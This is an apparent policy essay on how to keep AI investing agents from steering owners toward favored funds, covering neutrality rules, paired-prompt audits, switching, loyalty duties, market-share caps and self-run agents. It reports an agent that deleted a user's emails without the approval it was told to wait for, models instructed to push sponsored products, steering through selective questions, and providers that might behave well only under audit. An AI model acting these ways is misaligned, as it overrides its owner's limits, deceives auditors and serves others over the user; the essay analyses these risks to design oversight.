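No default is neutral in every sense. Suppose two companies sell identical funds and a platform has to invest each owner's money by default. If it always picks the same fund, it favors that company. If it picks at random, identical owners get different funds. If it splits every account equally between the funds, a company that launches a second copy of its fund would collect two-thirds of the money. Splitting the money equally between companies would prevent that, but a fund that charges 0.5 percent a year would get as much as one that charges 0.05 percent. Choosing the lowest fee favors large companies that can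 afford to charge less, and leaving the money in cash favors the bank that holds it. Lawmakers would have to decide which of these biases to accept.

The SEC proposed a broad neutrality rule in 2023. *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* would have required brokers and advisers to check whether the technology they used with investors put the firm's interests first. If it did, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect, though it could have chosen how. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough. Firms would also have had to keep written policies and records. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman, said in his *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* that the rule would cover interactions that might not count as advice or recommendations. Robinhood therefore could not have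 avoided the rule by saying that it recommends nothing. The rule would not have covered a model provider that was neither a broker nor an adviser.

Critics said the rule covered so much technology that it could apply to a spreadsheet, and that firms would drop useful tools instead of analyzing each one. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew the proposal and said any future action would start with a new one. A narrower rule could address much of the criticism by covering only software that ranks products or places orders, and only conflicts that involve a payment or the firm's own products.

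No firm ever had to comply with the SEC's proposal, so the evidence on neutrality rules comes from other markets. In 2020, after a European antitrust case, Google began showing buyers of new Android phones a choice of search engines. It auctioned places on the list to its rivals, which turned the remedy into another form of paid placement, until it dropped the auction in 2021. The economists Francesco Decarolis, Muxin Li and Filippo Paternollo found that measures against Google's default status cut its share by less than 1 percentage point in Europe but by more than 10 points in Russia, which had a strong local competitor. In a 2025 experiment, Hunt Allcott and colleagues made American Google users choose a search engine, which raised Bing's share by only 1.1 points. Paying people to try Bing for two weeks had a larger effect, because a third of them then preferred to keep it. A menu of AI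 models would probably change little unless owners could learn how the models differ.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act also bars the largest platforms from ranking their own products above their rivals'. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a similar rule for agents, but only where the steering materially undermines the user's interests. In investing, that condition would let Vanguard's robo-adviser recommend Vanguard's cheap index funds, while Schwab would have had trouble justifying its cash holdings.

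### Auditing a model with paired prompts

Regulators can enforce neutrality only if they can detect bias. An auditor could write descriptions of several hundred clients and make two copies of each, identical except for one detail, such as which company sells a fund. The auditor would submit each copy in a new conversation, in random order, and compare the average amounts the model puts into the fund. Changing the client's gender instead would test whether men and women get the same advice, and changing the model version would test whether an update altered the advice.

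The number of queries depends on how much the answers vary. For each of the two groups,

*n* = 2σ²(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²/δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers and δ is the smallest tilt worth finding. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent of the audits of a model with no tilt. Setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of catching a tilt of size δ. If answers vary by 10 percentage points and the tilt is 2 points, *n* is 2 × 100 × 7.84/4, or 392 queries per group.

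An auditor could reduce this number by comparing each client's two answers directly. If differences between clients account for half the variance, 196 pairs are enough. Smaller tilts require far more queries, because halving δ quadruples *n*. Detecting a half-point tilt takes 6,272 queries per group, which is still affordable for a regulator. An auditor who tests 20 fund companies should expect one false alarm on average, even if the model favors none of them. Setting a stricter threshold to prevent this would raise the number of queries per group from 392 to about 750.

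Paired testing has worked well for detecting bias in people. American housing agencies have long sent matched pairs of testers to look for racial discrimination. In a 2012 study, the economists Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar sent trained actors to financial advisers in the Boston area. The advisers tended to push actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the actors presented a diversified, low-cost portfolio. A real client would have had trouble discovering this from a single meeting.

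The test would miss anything that affects both copies equally. If a model favors large companies regardless of the detail under test, the two averages will match. An average can also hide a bias that affects only one group, such as people close to retirement. And a model that draws on months of conversation may treat a long-standing customer differently from a new test account.

An agent can also steer its owner through the questions it asks. If it asks whether the owner is excited about AI but not what fees they would accept, its recommendation may still follow reasonably from the owner's answers. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this risk with simulated shoppers, so it does not show how real people would respond. The search company Perplexity tried a commercial version of this, sponsored follow-up questions, but has reportedly phased them out. An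 auditor would need to test whole conversations to catch this kind of steering.

The main objection to audits is that a company could behave well only while being tested. Volkswagen did this with software that detected emissions tests and cut its diesel cars' pollution during them. Auditors could make cheating harder by testing through ordinary customer accounts without warning. Regulators could also compare the audit results with trades in real accounts. They can demand records of those trades from a broker, but not easily from a model provider.

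### Switching and portability

An owner who learns of a tilt can escape it only if another agent can do the same job. Warner's bill would give customers of very large online services the right to appoint an agent of their choice. A platform that offered its own agent would have to give competing agents equivalent access. The platform could refuse an agent that failed its security standards, but it would have to report the reason to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the agent's provider could appeal. A broker covered by the bill could no longer block agents just because it preferred to.

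Warner introduced the bill on July 21, 2026, and it went to the Senate commerce committee, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm. It might do little for investors. The June draft covers personal finance services, but its list of tasks that users can delegate includes shopping decisions and account settings, not trading. The draft also applies only to services with more than 50 million US customers, and Robinhood has about 29 million.

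Telephone regulation is a hopeful precedent. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, credits competition in that industry partly to rules that let customers attach their own equipment and keep their numbers when they changed carriers. Goodman also notes that the European Union has struggled to enforce its requirement that large platforms, including Apple and Meta, work with outside services.

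US brokers must transfer a customer's securities and cash on request, but nothing requires them to transfer an agent's instructions or memory. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* project is developing a protocol that connects chatbots to separate memory managers, which could let owners change providers without losing what their agent knows about them.

Easier switching could just move power from platforms to the companies that supply agents. *Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (2025) makes this objection and warns against assuming that either side represents users' interests. Published audits would help owners find an agent that represents theirs. The Stanford lab plans a neutral rating service for agents, which would let owners compare scores without running 784 queries themselves.

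### A duty of loyalty

Warner's bill would bar an agent from benefiting itself at the user's expense, causing foreseeable harm or going against the user's reasonable expectations. No contract or consent form could waive these duties. They would apply to a platform's own agent as well as to outside ones, and a provider would be responsible for a pattern of violations.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would place the duty on the companies that train and offer agents. It would cover only the task that the user delegated and would start in fields such as finance and health care. The company would also need the user's consent before some high-stakes actions. Loyal Agents' *Observable Contractual Loyalty* (2026) surveyed the consumer terms of leading AI models and found none that expressly accepted a duty of loyalty.

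Few owners would sue over a loss as small as the 50 cents a year in the earlier example. Warner's bill addresses this by counting every affected user as a separate violation when the FTC sets a fine.

The best evidence that loyalty duties help investors comes from annuities, a retirement product that often carries high fees. US states differ in whether brokers owe their customers a fiduciary duty under common law. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi used these differences to estimate that the duty raised the risk-adjusted return on the annuities people bought by 0.25 percentage points a year, or $250 a year on a $100,000 investment.

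The same duty may be harder to enforce against software. Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Goodman adds that a plausible but mistaken guess about what the user wants may be hard to distinguish from favoritism. Financial advice also has problems besides conflicts of interest. Reuter and Schoar (2024) point out in *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice* that the cost of providing advice also limits who gets it and how good it is.

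Kolt's objection is strongest for tilts that nobody intended. A regulator can find a contract that pays the model's provider for each recommendation, or a hidden instruction to mention a partner's funds first, without interpreting the model. For unintended tilts, the duty could require providers to run regular audits and correct any tilts they find.

### Limits on market share and votes

Lawmakers could also cap how much money or how many votes one company can influence, whatever its intentions. In the earlier illustration, a cap that cut a model provider's share of accounts from 60 to 30 percent would reduce the money it influences from $420 million to $210 million. The other $210 million would still move if the replacement models had the same tilt, and the leading models tend to give similar advice.

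India has tried such a cap on payment apps. In 2020 the operator of the country's main instant-payment network limited each app to 30 percent of transactions. The two largest apps were already above the limit, and the operator has postponed the deadline more than once. In the United States, a 1994 law bars a bank from buying another across state lines if the combined bank would hold more than 10 percent of the country's deposits. The law doesn't restrict a bank that grows by attracting customers, and JPMorgan Chase has passed 10 percent.

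A cap on each provider's share forces some people to give up the model they prefer. Capping only the defaults would avoid this. A platform could assign no more than 30 percent of undecided owners to any one provider and let everyone else choose freely. But some owners would then get different models despite being in the same circumstances, which would conflict with the principle of equal advice for equal clients.

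For index funds, the limit could apply to votes. Padfield (2026), in *After Years of Weaponizing Shareholder Voting, Will the Big Three Escape Accountability?*, describes a form of mirror voting in which a manager controls only a tenth of its index funds' votes and splits the rest in the same proportions as other investors' votes. Suppose shareholders vote 60 of a company's 100 shares, and index funds cast 20 of those votes against a proposal. Supporters then need more than 75 percent of the other 40 votes for a majority. If the funds cast only 2 votes against the proposal and mirrored other investors with the remaining 18, supporters would need about 52 percent.

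Padfield, a conservative critic of the Big Three, doubts that this would solve the problem, because managers could still press companies in private meetings and others might push their own agendas instead. Proxy advisers would be the most likely to benefit. Padfield also wants "passive" funds that vote actively to disclose this prominently, but savers may respond to that no more than the book buyers did to "Sponsored" labels.

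### Agents that owners run themselves

Owners could avoid much of a provider's control by running their own agents. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) calls for agents that answer only to their users. It recommends public access to computing power and independent models, open technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors. Hadfield and Koh note that anyone can download an "open-weight" model to their own computer and modify it. Its developer can't add hidden instructions to that copy, replace it or switch it off.

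The developer's training still shapes what a downloaded model recommends. Lee and colleagues found marked preferences among sectors in DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3, which are all open-weight models. But an owner can keep the same version for years, so an audit's results stay valid until the owner changes the model.

Better instructions may provide some of the same protection with much less effort. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested 12 models that had been told to favor sponsored products. A user prompt of about 30 tokens asking for a comparison table reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero across two from OpenAI. Such a prompt helps only owners who suspect a problem, and the table won't help them if it leaves out the cheapest fund.

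Security is the strongest argument against do-it-yourself agents. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework released without safety guardrails. A Meta security researcher told her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval, but it deleted them without waiting. An agent that sold shares without approval could do more lasting damage. Keeping a small balance in a dedicated account, like Robinhood's, limits how much an owner can lose. Warner's draft would also require people who run their own agents to register with the FTC before connecting to a large platform, which could discourage many of them.

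Most of these options target providers, platforms or fund managers. Index publishers and the authors of shared strategies would face little beyond disclosure.

| Option | Party it restrains most | What that party could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Model provider and platform | Steer openly, if few people react |
| Ban on paid placement | Fund companies that would pay, and whoever would take the money | Favor its own products |
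| Equal treatment of rival products | Platform or provider that sells investments | Choose which features count in the ranking |
| Equal advice for equal clients | Model provider | Give everyone the same poor advice |
| Audits with paired prompts | Model provider | Steer through questions or memory |
| Portability | Platform | Influence agents through its tools and data |
| Duty of loyalty | Model provider and platform | Make honest mistakes |
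| Cap on market share | Largest model providers | Share a tilt with their rivals |
| Cap on votes | Index-fund manager | Press companies in private |
| Agents that owners run | Model provider | Shape the model before its release |
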